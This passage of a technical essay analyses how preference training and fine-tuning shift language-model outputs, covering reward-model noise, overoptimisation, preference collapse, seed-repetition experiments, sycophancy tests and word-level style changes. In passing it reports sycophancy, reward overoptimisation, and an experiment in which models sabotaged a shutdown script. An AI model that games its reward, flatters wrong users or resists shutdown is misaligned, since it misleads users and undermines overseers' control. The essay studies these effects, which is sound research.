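exp[β(μ₁ − μ₀) + β²(σ₁² − σ₀²)/2]

Independent noise with the same variance in both groups cancels out of this expression. If the variances differ, the noisier group's share increases. Suppose endorsing and correcting answers have the same mean reward, but the standard deviation is 1 for endorsing answers and 0.5 for corrections. At β = 2, the odds of endorsement rise by a factor of exp(1.5), about 4.5, and the endorsement rate rises from 30% to about 66%. Fresh noise with the same variances would also raise the rate, so these random errors produce a directional distortion.

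The calculation assumes that each group contains many answers with independent errors. If each group contained a single answer, the log-odds would shift by β times the difference between two random errors. That difference is zero on average, so the shift would only be noise that varies between prompts. In the example, even with 100 endorsing answers, the standard error of the average weight would be 73% of its expected value. With 10,000, it would be 7%. A prompt has far more possible answers than that, but a reward model will make nearly the same error on two answers that differ by a comma, so not all errors are independent. Best-of-N has the same tendency when N is at least three, but when N is two, neither group has an advantage if their means are equal.

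In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on where reward models are unreliable. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five small language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On data like their training data, the 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

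When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on chat answers. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased their disagreement about its outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The variance calculation implies a pull towards unusual answers if errors are larger on answers unlike the ones the raters saw, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test that.

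In tests, averaging five reward models worked better than using one, and five with different pretraining seeds worked better than five that differed only in fine-tuning. Averaging could not remove the errors that all five shared. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat models overused formulaic layouts.

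Later researchers have looked for ways to combine reward models that need less computation, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including averaging their parameters. Hahm and colleagues tried parameter averaging on their own problem, using models that had all learned from the same slanted comparisons, and the share of answers with "AI" still reached 100%.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

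Optimising against an imperfect reward can eventually make answers worse. The best-known study of this effect is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). According to Eisenstein and colleagues, researchers in this line of work simulate a "true" reward alongside a learned one, and find that optimising the learned reward enough makes the true one fall.

The same mathematics explains the turning point. Shapira and colleagues prove that as β increases, the average of any behaviour changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward among the answers the model gives at that β. When the behaviour is the true reward, this means that quality improves while the better of the model's current answers tend to get higher learned rewards, and declines once they tend to get lower ones.

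In an invented example, a starting model gives poor answers 60% of the time, good ones 39% and padded ones 1%. The learned reward is 0 for poor answers, 1 for good ones and 2 for padded ones. The true reward is 1 for good answers and 0 for the others.

| β | Share of padded answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
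| 2 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.28 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 79% | 1.79 | 0.21 |

At first the model mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Later it has few poor answers left, and most of the remaining gain in score comes from replacing good answers with padded ones. Testing the reward model on the starting model's answers would barely reveal that it overrates padding, because only one in a hundred of those answers is padded.

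β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Two reward models that rank answers identically can therefore move a language model by very different amounts. In experiments reported in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the reward model with the widest spread of scores produced the largest rise in its own reward. It was also inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the most effective either.

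### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Optimisation can change the balance between answers even when the reward model has no errors at all. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. At β = 1, the trained model's share for answer A out of two answers is

(starting share × preference for A) / (starting share × preference for A + the same product for B)

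If 60% of raters prefer A and the starting model gives it 90% of the time, the trained model gives it 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93% of the time. The trained model matches the raters' 60% only if the starting model is evenly split. If the starting share is 0% or 100%, it stays there whatever the raters prefer, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

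At higher pressure, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer can still end up strongly favouring one. If raters prefer answer A by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Training at β = 10 raises those odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so A's share becomes about 98%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose penalties corresponding to a β between 10 and 100. At β = 10, from the same even start, a preference held by 80% of raters gives the favoured answer a probability of 99.9999%.

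Whether this is a distortion depends on what the outputs are meant to match. If the developer wants the model to reflect people's tastes in two drinks, a model that suggests coffee 98% of the time is far off. But if raters were choosing between a right and a wrong answer and 40% of them chose the wrong one by mistake, a model that gives the right answer 98% of the time is much better than one that gives it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that sharpening works like a majority vote when raters disagree because of random error. It therefore undoes some of the damage from randomly flipped labels, but the reward model cannot distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion.

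Xiao and colleagues also looked for collapse in practice, using pairs of answers generated with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since a longer text's probability is the product of more probabilities. The finding is therefore weak evidence about minority opinions, because a model can express two views equally often, in many different wordings, and still give one particular long answer far less probability than one particular short answer.

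Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many answers, which in theory reproduces the proportions in the raters' preferences. Applied directly, it made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, because almost all possible strings of text are meaningless and nothing kept the model away from them. They had to restrict the new term to text that was reasonably probable under the starting model. The starting model therefore introduces bias through the formula, but it also keeps the output readable.

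Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the size of a majority directly. They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples. These examples came from survey results, not from people rating a model. They trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers and makes the better ones more probable.

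All five methods exaggerated the majority on questions that the training data covered. SFT alone did so too, which the exponential formula doesn't explain, because ideal imitation would reproduce the proportions in the data. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues counted the full probabilities of the answers instead of only the most probable answer. Exaggerated majorities are therefore not enough to show that optimisation against a reward caused the exaggeration.

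Another of their results fits the formula well. They took models that already had a political lean and trained them further on a balanced mixture. With balanced preferences the reward gap is zero, so the formula multiplies the odds by 1 and the lean should stay. DPO mostly preserved the lean, and removing a strong one took a clear majority of opposing examples. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture, however, removed the lean whatever it had been initially.

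### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula treats every prompt separately and lets the developer choose any probabilities. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on some questions changes its answers to others. Liu and colleagues found that answers to questions outside their training data also moved towards the majority, though by less, and levelled off once the majority exceeded about 70%. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, and that relaxing either assumption could alter the predicted effect.

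Developers also stop training early, before the model reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues expect this to reduce the bias without removing it, since the model is still heading for the same target. The route matters as well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised model that follows the gradient of the average reward, with no KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then

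rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Gradient training scales each answer's update by the answer's current probability. Suppose two good answers both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 40% and 10%, while bad answers earn 0 and make up the other 50%. The exponential formula would keep the ratio between the good answers at 4 to 1 for any β. In gradient training, the average reward is 0.5, so each good answer scores 0.5 above average. Their updates are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the more common answer increases its lead although it is no better.

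Sinha and colleagues claim that this collapse doesn't depend on unequal rewards, but in their own equation the probabilities don't change if every answer earns the same reward, because every aᵢ is then zero. A KL penalty would change the objective and make the reweighted distribution the optimum again, so the drift should matter most when the penalty is weak or training ends early.

The size of the shift also depends on the algorithm. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the two methods ending with GRPO exaggerated the majority least. They suggest that once nearly all the answers GRPO samples agree, their rewards hardly differ, so the model has little left to learn from. DPO doesn't sample answers during training, so it keeps shifting the model toward the majority.

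Sinha and colleagues also used GRPO to train a model on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, and added a bonus for random behaviour. The model still put most of its probability on one region. The regions were symmetrical, so the reward cannot explain why the model favoured that one, and a run with a different seed could have favoured another.

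## What experiment can tell direction from noise?

Testing a single trained model shows how far its answers have moved from the starting point, but not whether another run of the same training would move them the same way. A developer has to repeat the process to find out, and which parts they repeat determines which kinds of noise the test can rule out.

Suppose a model endorses users' false beliefs in 30% of its answers after SFT. Its developer suspects that training on human comparisons raises that rate and wants to test this.

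### Choosing the reference, the sign and the prompts

The developer should write down the reference and the expected sign of the change before training. Here the reference is the model just after SFT, and the prediction is that the rate will rise. Predicting the sign makes a small number of runs more informative. If each run were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by chance, all five runs would show a rise one time in 32. A developer who would also have reported five falls has a one in 16 chance of a false finding. With only three runs, the chance of three rises is one in eight.

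The experiment should sample many answers to each prompt. With one answer per prompt, a model that always endorses the false belief on 30% of prompts and never on the rest looks the same as a model that endorses it 30% of the time on every prompt. The difference matters because weak optimisation can easily shift the second model's answers but should barely shift the first model's, which never vary on a given prompt.

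The experiment should also vary the wording and whether the model reasons before answering. Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers with known majorities. They found that the models exaggerated the majority when answering directly, but stayed close to the proportions in the training data when they reasoned first.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that, among other causes besides noise, a model's answers can vary because a question is ambiguous and different samples answer different readings of it. The paper cites an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. Later researchers found that the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

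The other cause is indifference. When researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, the models seemed to favour some countries. But when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. A model that has to name a country may follow a weak association with the name, and if it does so consistently, its choices will look like a directional preference. Prompts should therefore be clear and let the model say it has no preference.

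### Repeating the training

Suppose the developer tries two recipes for preference training and runs each five times with new seeds.

| Recipe | Endorsement rate in five runs | Mean shift from 30% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 41, 44, 39, 43, 43% | +12 points | 0.9 |
| Wavering | 20, 45, 28, 38, 24% | +1 point | 4.6 |

The standard error is the standard deviation among the runs, 2.0 or 10.3 points, divided by the square root of five. The steady recipe has a clear directional effect. The wavering recipe doesn't, although each of its runs appears to show one when taken alone. If every rate comes from 10,000 answers, 50 to each of 200 prompts, the sampling error is only about half a point, so even the run at 28% is more than three sampling standard errors below the starting rate. A developer who trained only one run could have reported a large rise, from the run at 45%, or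 a large fall, from the run at 20%.

The wavering recipe may still have an average effect. With five runs, its 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 14. Measuring its effect as precisely as the steady recipe's would take about 130 runs.

Both patterns occur in practice. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs per setting that differed only in their seed. Harmfulness rose in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme setting, a small Llama model trained on example answers ended with harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

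*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case closer to the wavering recipe. The study ran reinforcement learning three times with a reward for accuracy and measured a "dependence gap", which it uses to judge how faithful a model's reasoning is. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own, with a mean of 0.029 and a standard error of 0.053. With a reward for faithfulness, the gaps were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, with a mean of 0.084 and a standard error of 0.014.

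Repeated training runs can agree on one trait and vary widely on another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three identical fine-tuning runs scored close to 76 and the third scored 68.7, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, in traces of similar length. The paper estimates that it would take about 11 runs per condition to confirm its largest effect on the score, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the noise itself. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

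### What a new seed changes

A random seed can vary the training or only the test. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measured how often a model gives in to other models that assert a wrong answer, and used three seeds to vary which wrong answers those models asserted. The rate of giving in ranged only from 75.75% to 79.5%, so it doesn't depend much on the particular wrong answers. Because the seeds changed only the test, the result doesn't show what retraining would do.

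Rerunning preference training with a new seed for the language model reuses the same labels and reward model, so it can't reveal a chance bias in the labels, such as the one towards bullet points. Each run needs new labels, or at least a new reward model fitted to a fresh sample of the existing comparisons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a similar check for fine-tuning on documents, in which each of five runs drew a new sample from the same pool.

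A variance-component model estimates how much each source contributes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* applied one to 16 language models that rated school lessons. *Knowledge without Wisdom* attributes only 15% of the squared error to the choice of model and prompt, which suggests that the models share most of their errors. For a training experiment, a simple version is

shift = μ + run effect + prompt effect + run-by-prompt effect + sampling error

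where μ is the average shift. With S runs, P prompts and K answers per prompt in each run, the squared standard error of the estimated μ is

σ²(run)/S + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(run × prompt)/(SP) + σ²(sampling)/(SPK)

Suppose the four standard deviations are 10, 20, 15 and 46 points. One run with 50 answers to each of 200 prompts has a standard error of 10.2 points, and doubling the number of answers barely changes it. Five runs with 10 answers per prompt also produce 10,000 answers in total, but the standard error is 4.7 points. Extra answers from one model take little compute, but they reduce only the last term.

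### Finding the stage responsible

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of all post-training stages. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer similar prompts alike, increased sycophancy most in base models and hardly at all in instruction-tuned ones. The paper suggests that RLHF protects against the problem. But instruction-tuned models have normally been through SFT as well, so the protection could come from either stage.

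To separate the effects of the training stages, the developer should compare checkpoints taken after each stage of the same run. Suppose five SFT runs give endorsement rates of 25, 35, 30, 38 and 22%, and preference training then raises them to 31, 40, 37, 44 and 28%. The averages are 30% and 36%. If the developer treats these as two unrelated groups, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of 4.2 and could easily be chance. But within each run, the rate rose by 6, 5, 7, 6 and 6 points, and the average rise has a standard error of only 0.3. Most of the variation between runs came from SFT, and subtracting each run's starting rate removes it.

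*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on an unusual task, training a model to describe its own internal activity. Over five seeds, moving from SFT to DPO raised one score by 0.089, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.010.

The effect of a training stage can also depend on the stages before it. To isolate the last stage, Liu and colleagues used balanced data in the earlier ones, so most models began the last stage with no strong preference for either group's opinions. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated majorities least of the five methods they tried, while the same two stages in reverse order exaggerated them strongly. A developer who measures the effect of DPO in one pipeline therefore can't assume it will be the same in another.

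The base model can even determine the sign. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one that invites the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks the model to choose an allocation level, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shows the expected bias.

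They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and no human comparisons. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores averaged over the three seeds correlated with those of the publicly released fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They conclude that averaging recovers the direction of most biases. In more than two-thirds of cases, the majority of seeds agreed with the released model or the difference was too small to be significant. This criterion is lenient because two scores near zero will usually meet it.

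The released versions of OLMo and T5 had moved in opposite directions on a measure of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of valid arguments. OLMo's score fell from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. To test whether the data caused this, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two fine-tuning datasets. Most versions of OLMo still scored negative, and most versions of T5 still scored positive. Across all 32 biases, grouping the models by base model gave a cluster score of 0.104, where 1 would mean perfectly separate groups. Grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and grouping them randomly gave 0.014.

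Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. But both base models scored close to zero on the believability measure, so the shift away from them happened during fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning brings out tendencies that differ between base models. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could partly explain why their results differ. Either way, a shift that has the same sign in every run from one base model may have the opposite sign in another, and repeating the training on the same base model with new seeds won't reveal this.

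### Mirrored prompts

When a model endorses a false claim more often after the user asserts it, the model may be agreeing with the user, or any mention of the claim may make its answer less certain. To tell these apart, the developer can ask the same question in three prompts: one where the user asserts the claim, one where the user asserts its opposite, and a neutral control where the user gives no opinion.

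Let a₀ be the share of answers that endorse the claim after the neutral prompt, a₊ the share when the user asserts the claim, and a₋ the share when the user asserts the opposite. Then

movement towards the user = (a₊ − a₋) / 2

movement common to both = (a₊ + a₋) / 2 − a₀

Here are three invented models:

| Model | Neutral | User asserts the claim | User asserts the opposite | Towards the user | Common to both |
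|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 20% | 40% | 8% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Unsettled | 20% | 35% | 35% | 0 | +15 points |
| Contrarian | 20% | 10% | 30% | −10 points | 0 |

If a test included only prompts that assert the false claim, both the agreeable and the unsettled model would show large rises in error and be labelled sycophantic. An accuracy score would hardly reflect the agreeable model's behaviour, because agreeing with users also makes it right more often when they are right. Its error rate averaged over the mirrored pair is 24%, against 20% after the neutral prompt. Even that 4-point difference is mostly an effect of the percentage scale. In log-odds, the model's error rises by 0.98 when the user asserts the false claim and falls by 1.06 when the user asserts the true one, which is almost symmetrical.

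The neutral control matters most in tests that count changed answers. Suppose a model endorses a claim 20% of the time, and a tester asks the same neutral question twice in separate conversations. The two answers will differ 32% of the time through sampling alone. If the user asserts the claim the second time and the endorsement rate rises to 40%, the answers will differ 44% of the time: 32% of pairs move towards the claim and 12% move away, for a net movement of 20 points. Reporting that the model "changed its mind in 44% of cases" would make the effect look more than twice as large as it is. If the second question comes later in the same conversation, where the model can see its first answer, the control should be a neutral follow-up at the same point.

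Graham and colleagues included some mirrored prompts in a small test of 20 factual questions. In one, the user either asserts or denies that black is due after eight reds in a row at roulette. In another, the user reports that five other AI systems said yes, or that they said no. Each question also had a neutral version, and the researchers drew 20 answers to every version. A language model then sorted the 60 answers to each question into incompatible positions. From the sizes of these groups, the researchers calculated

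total spread = spread associated with the framing + spread within each framing

Every chat model from OpenAI and Anthropic took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Where a model's answers varied appreciably, the spread within each framing was several times larger than the spread associated with the framing, so most of the variation was scatter unrelated to the prompts' cues. However, the calculation ignores the direction in which the answers moved, so an agreeable model and a contrarian one could get the same result. A tester would also need to check that direction to detect sycophancy.

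### More labels and more pressure

Two further tests change the scale of the training to check whether the shift behaves like a directional effect. The first increases the number of labels. When raters choose about evenly between two kinds of answer, the score gap estimated from n comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n. With 400 comparisons that is 0.1 points, so the gap of 0.12 in favour of bullets in the earlier example could well be chance. With 6,400 comparisons the standard error falls to 0.025. A chance gap will most likely have shrunk towards zero by then, so if the gap is still around 0.12, nearly five standard errors from zero, raters probably do prefer bullets.

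The new labels have to come from the same kind of raters doing the same task, since different raters may have different tastes. Adding labels also does not remove noise from the training seed. It can strengthen a directional effect, because a reward model may fail to learn a weak shared taste from a few hundred comparisons but learn it well from many thousands.

The other test increases the optimisation pressure, β. In the earlier example with a half-point reward gap, the log-odds of endorsement rise by 0.5 × β, so the endorsement rate goes from 41% at β = 1 to 76% at β = 4. If the measured rates follow a curve like this, the reward is probably causing the shift, since sampling error should not grow with β.

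But an accidental preference in the reward model grows in the same way. At β = 4, a chance gap of 0.12 points turns an even split between bulleted and plain answers into 62% bulleted. If the gap varies between reward models with mean g and standard deviation s, the shift in log-odds has mean βg and standard deviation βs. More pressure (a higher β) increases both by the same factor, so the developer can see a preference more easily but still can't tell whether it is an accident. To find out, the developer needs several reward models, each fitted to fresh labels.

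A directional effect doesn't always grow with pressure either. A rate close to 100% has little room to rise, and GRPO may stop learning once its sampled answers agree. The shift can also reverse if a few rare answers of the opposite kind score highest. Random reward errors can also produce a shift that grows with β² if they are larger for one kind of answer than another, even when raters have no preference. Measuring the rate at several values of β is therefore more informative than comparing only low and high pressure.

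### Dividing up the errors of one model

Repeated training is expensive, so researchers have also looked for direction in the errors of a single finished model. *The Hot Mess of AI* is the most prominent attempt. Hägele and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and split the average error into two parts:

average error = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

Here y gives the right answer a probability of 1, and f is the set of probabilities that one sample assigns to the options. The average of the samples, f̄, is their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. The term KL(y‖f̄) is the bias, and the other term is the variance. Suppose there are two options, and two samples give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average error is 0.40. The rescaled geometric mean gives the right option a probability of 0.75, and the error of that average is 0.29. The bias is therefore 0.29,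 and the variance is the remaining 0.11. Variance makes up 28% of the error, a share that Hägele and colleagues call the error-incoherence.

Their tests included GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. The share of error due to variance rose with longer reasoning, and it also depended on model size and question difficulty. In larger versions of the open model Qwen3, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

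Graham and colleagues object to how the calculation works when each sample is a single letter, as it was in the comparisons between open models of different sizes. Each answer then has a probability of almost 1 for the chosen option and almost 0 for the rest. The geometric mean of many such answers puts nearly all its probability on the most common one. If that answer is right, the bias is close to zero, and virtually all of the error counts as variance. They illustrate this with nine invented answers to a question with three options:

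| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1 |
| Four right, the other five split three and two between the wrong options | 0.997 |
| Three on each option | 0.94 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score for incoherence. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends when they also tried a version based on the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities. That version only reduces the problem. A model that guesses equally among the answers would score 0.5, but the model that is right eight times out of nine would still score 0.89.

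This property makes the measure unsuitable for detecting the distortion in the running example. Suppose the developer's questions have two options, and training raises the rate of false answers on every question from 30% to 42%. The right answer is still the most common one for each question, so the measure would class almost all of the error as variance both before and after training, even though the rate moved in the same direction on every question.

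The measure can also rise with model size, even though larger models contradict themselves less. Over a whole test, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, a small model might answer each of 100 questions ten times, giving the same wrong answer every time on 50 questions and the right answer eight times out of ten on the others. Then 100 answers differ from its most common answer and 600 are wrong, which gives 17%. A large model might give the same wrong answer every time on only 10 questions and the right answer nine times out of ten on the rest. Then 90 answers differ and 190 are wrong, which gives 47%.

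Graham and colleagues reanalysed the answers of three families of open models on the hardest fifth of MMLU. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. But four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. I find this a convincing case against the claim about model size. It is weaker against the finding on reasoning length, because Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models for a probability for every option, which avoids most of the problem with the geometric mean. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions that finding, suggesting that the link with length may be a property of the questions and not of the models.

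The published replies answer an earlier critique, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which made the related objection that a model with almost no errors can count as highly incoherent. “Hot Mess” co-author Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure describes only what kind of failures remain, not how many there are. He also accepted that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as coherent. In another reply, the team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Neither reply addresses the geometric mean.

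Graham and colleagues' measure doesn't compare answers with a correct one. They drew 20 answers to each of 175 questions, chosen to be clear and either high-stakes or easy to judge, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into incompatible positions, and they measured the spread as the entropy of the group sizes. Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06, equivalent to 1.06 equally common positions per question.

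They then tested versions of GPT-4.1 given further SFT on narrow datasets, such as insecure code. Researchers use such models to study misbehaviour, and usually report how often the models give harmful answers. The insecure-code model had a spread of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Two of the least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, so some of their contradictions may reflect lost ability. Other narrowly trained models contradicted themselves without that loss. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought consistency back to normal for the models trained on politically slanted economics answers.

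Answers can scatter in this way and still be distorted in one direction. If the rate of harmful answers rises in every training run, the shift has a direction even when the model's answers contradict one another. Low spread doesn't rule out distortion either, because the spread would be zero whether a model endorsed every false belief or corrected them all.

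## Which way do style, opinions and agreement with the user move?

After post-training, models from different developers open their answers with similar phrases, overuse some of the same words and often defer to users who are wrong. Some of these changes also appear in models trained without human comparisons, so comparisons between models need to account for which training stages differ.

### Comparing two models word by word

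In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared base models with their finished versions one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They had the finished model answer a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked where the finished model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. A position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

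Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens in Llama-2-chat's answers were unshifted, meaning the base model also ranked them first, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The remaining, shifted tokens mostly set the tone or layout, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the number that opens a list. In one answer, the dog breed the user had asked for and the animal's weight and length were unshifted. The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on.

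Llama-2-chat was trained with both SFT and RLHF. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were trained with SFT only, and found similar shares of shifted tokens and many of the same words. The similar shifts in all three pairs of models are good evidence of a direction, but not evidence that human comparisons caused it. Vicuna may, however, have copied habits that ChatGPT learned from human feedback, because its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

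A small share of tokens can still account for most of the change in behaviour. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, found that base models tend to be uncertain at the positions where the finished model differs. In one comparison, the base model's most likely token had a probability below 50% at 11% of positions, and these included over 80% of the positions where the finished model differed. That fits the formula for optimisation, in which weak pressure changes probabilities most where no option dominates. They then let a small chat model insert words wherever a large base model was uncertain, which affected about 10% of the tokens. On 11 tests, the base version of Llama-2-70B averaged 33.8%, the small chat model 42.5% and the combination 57.9%, slightly more than the large chat model's 56.7%.

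Some habits that training adds also change the content of an answer. One of the 11 tests describes people who flip a coin or leave it alone, and asks which side ends facing up. The large chat models tended to reply that the chance was 50%. Gemma-2-27B's chat version scored 11.3%, far worse than guessing between heads and tails, so its errors had a clear direction.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the change is style. They froze all of a Llama-2 base model except its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate Llama-2-chat. The trained layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in avoiding harmful and toxic answers, 78% of its gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain on school mathematics.

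In one problem, the model with the new layer worked out the cost of some pastries in the same steps as the chat model, but it added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. The step-by-step style made a correct answer more likely for both models, but the addition depended on earlier layers.

### What the comparison misses

Comparing ranks can miss large changes in probability and pick up tiny ones. Suppose a base model answers "Yes" 51% of the time and "No" 49%, and training raises "Yes" to 99%. The method counts the position as unshifted because "Yes" was already the top choice, even though "No" has almost disappeared. If training instead moved "Yes" from 49% to 51%, the method would count the position as marginal, even though the probabilities had barely changed.

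The method also follows a single answer written by the finished model and leaves out the answers the base model would have given on its own. If that answer opens with a compliment, the base model will probably continue in the same tone, so later positions look unshifted even if the base model would never have opened that way.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, avoids the problem with ranks by measuring how far the whole distribution moves at each position. It studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which involves no human comparisons. The distribution hardly moved at more than 98% of positions under one training recipe and more than 83% under another. SFT on the same base model moved the distribution at many more positions.

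The team also tested whether the few changed tokens mattered. Inserting a small number of the trained model's choices into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the accuracy gain, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions removed it. However, lists of shifted words can be misleading, because a word can be common at positions that moved a lot without usually shifting itself. "The" was among the most common tokens at those positions, but the distribution had barely moved at most of the places where "the" occurred.

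In two other comparisons, SFT also changed the wording more than this kind of reinforcement learning did. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one base model on the same mathematics problems with each method. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with SFT affecting more of the words used for formatting and description. A developer who finds a new verbal habit in a finished model therefore has good reason to check the SFT stage first.

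Reasoning models show a different pattern over the length of an answer. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter models. The share of tokens on which they disagreed fell to about 20% early on, then rose again to about 30%. Disagreements clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Size can't explain all of this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. But the developers of these reasoning models trained them to imitate another model's reasoning, so their tendency to write "wait" is again a product of SFT.

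### Overused words

Human raters are a more plausible source for some of the vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The instruction-tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. It also used 813 of these more often than the human authors had, so the training moved its word use away from both the base model's and the humans'.

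| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

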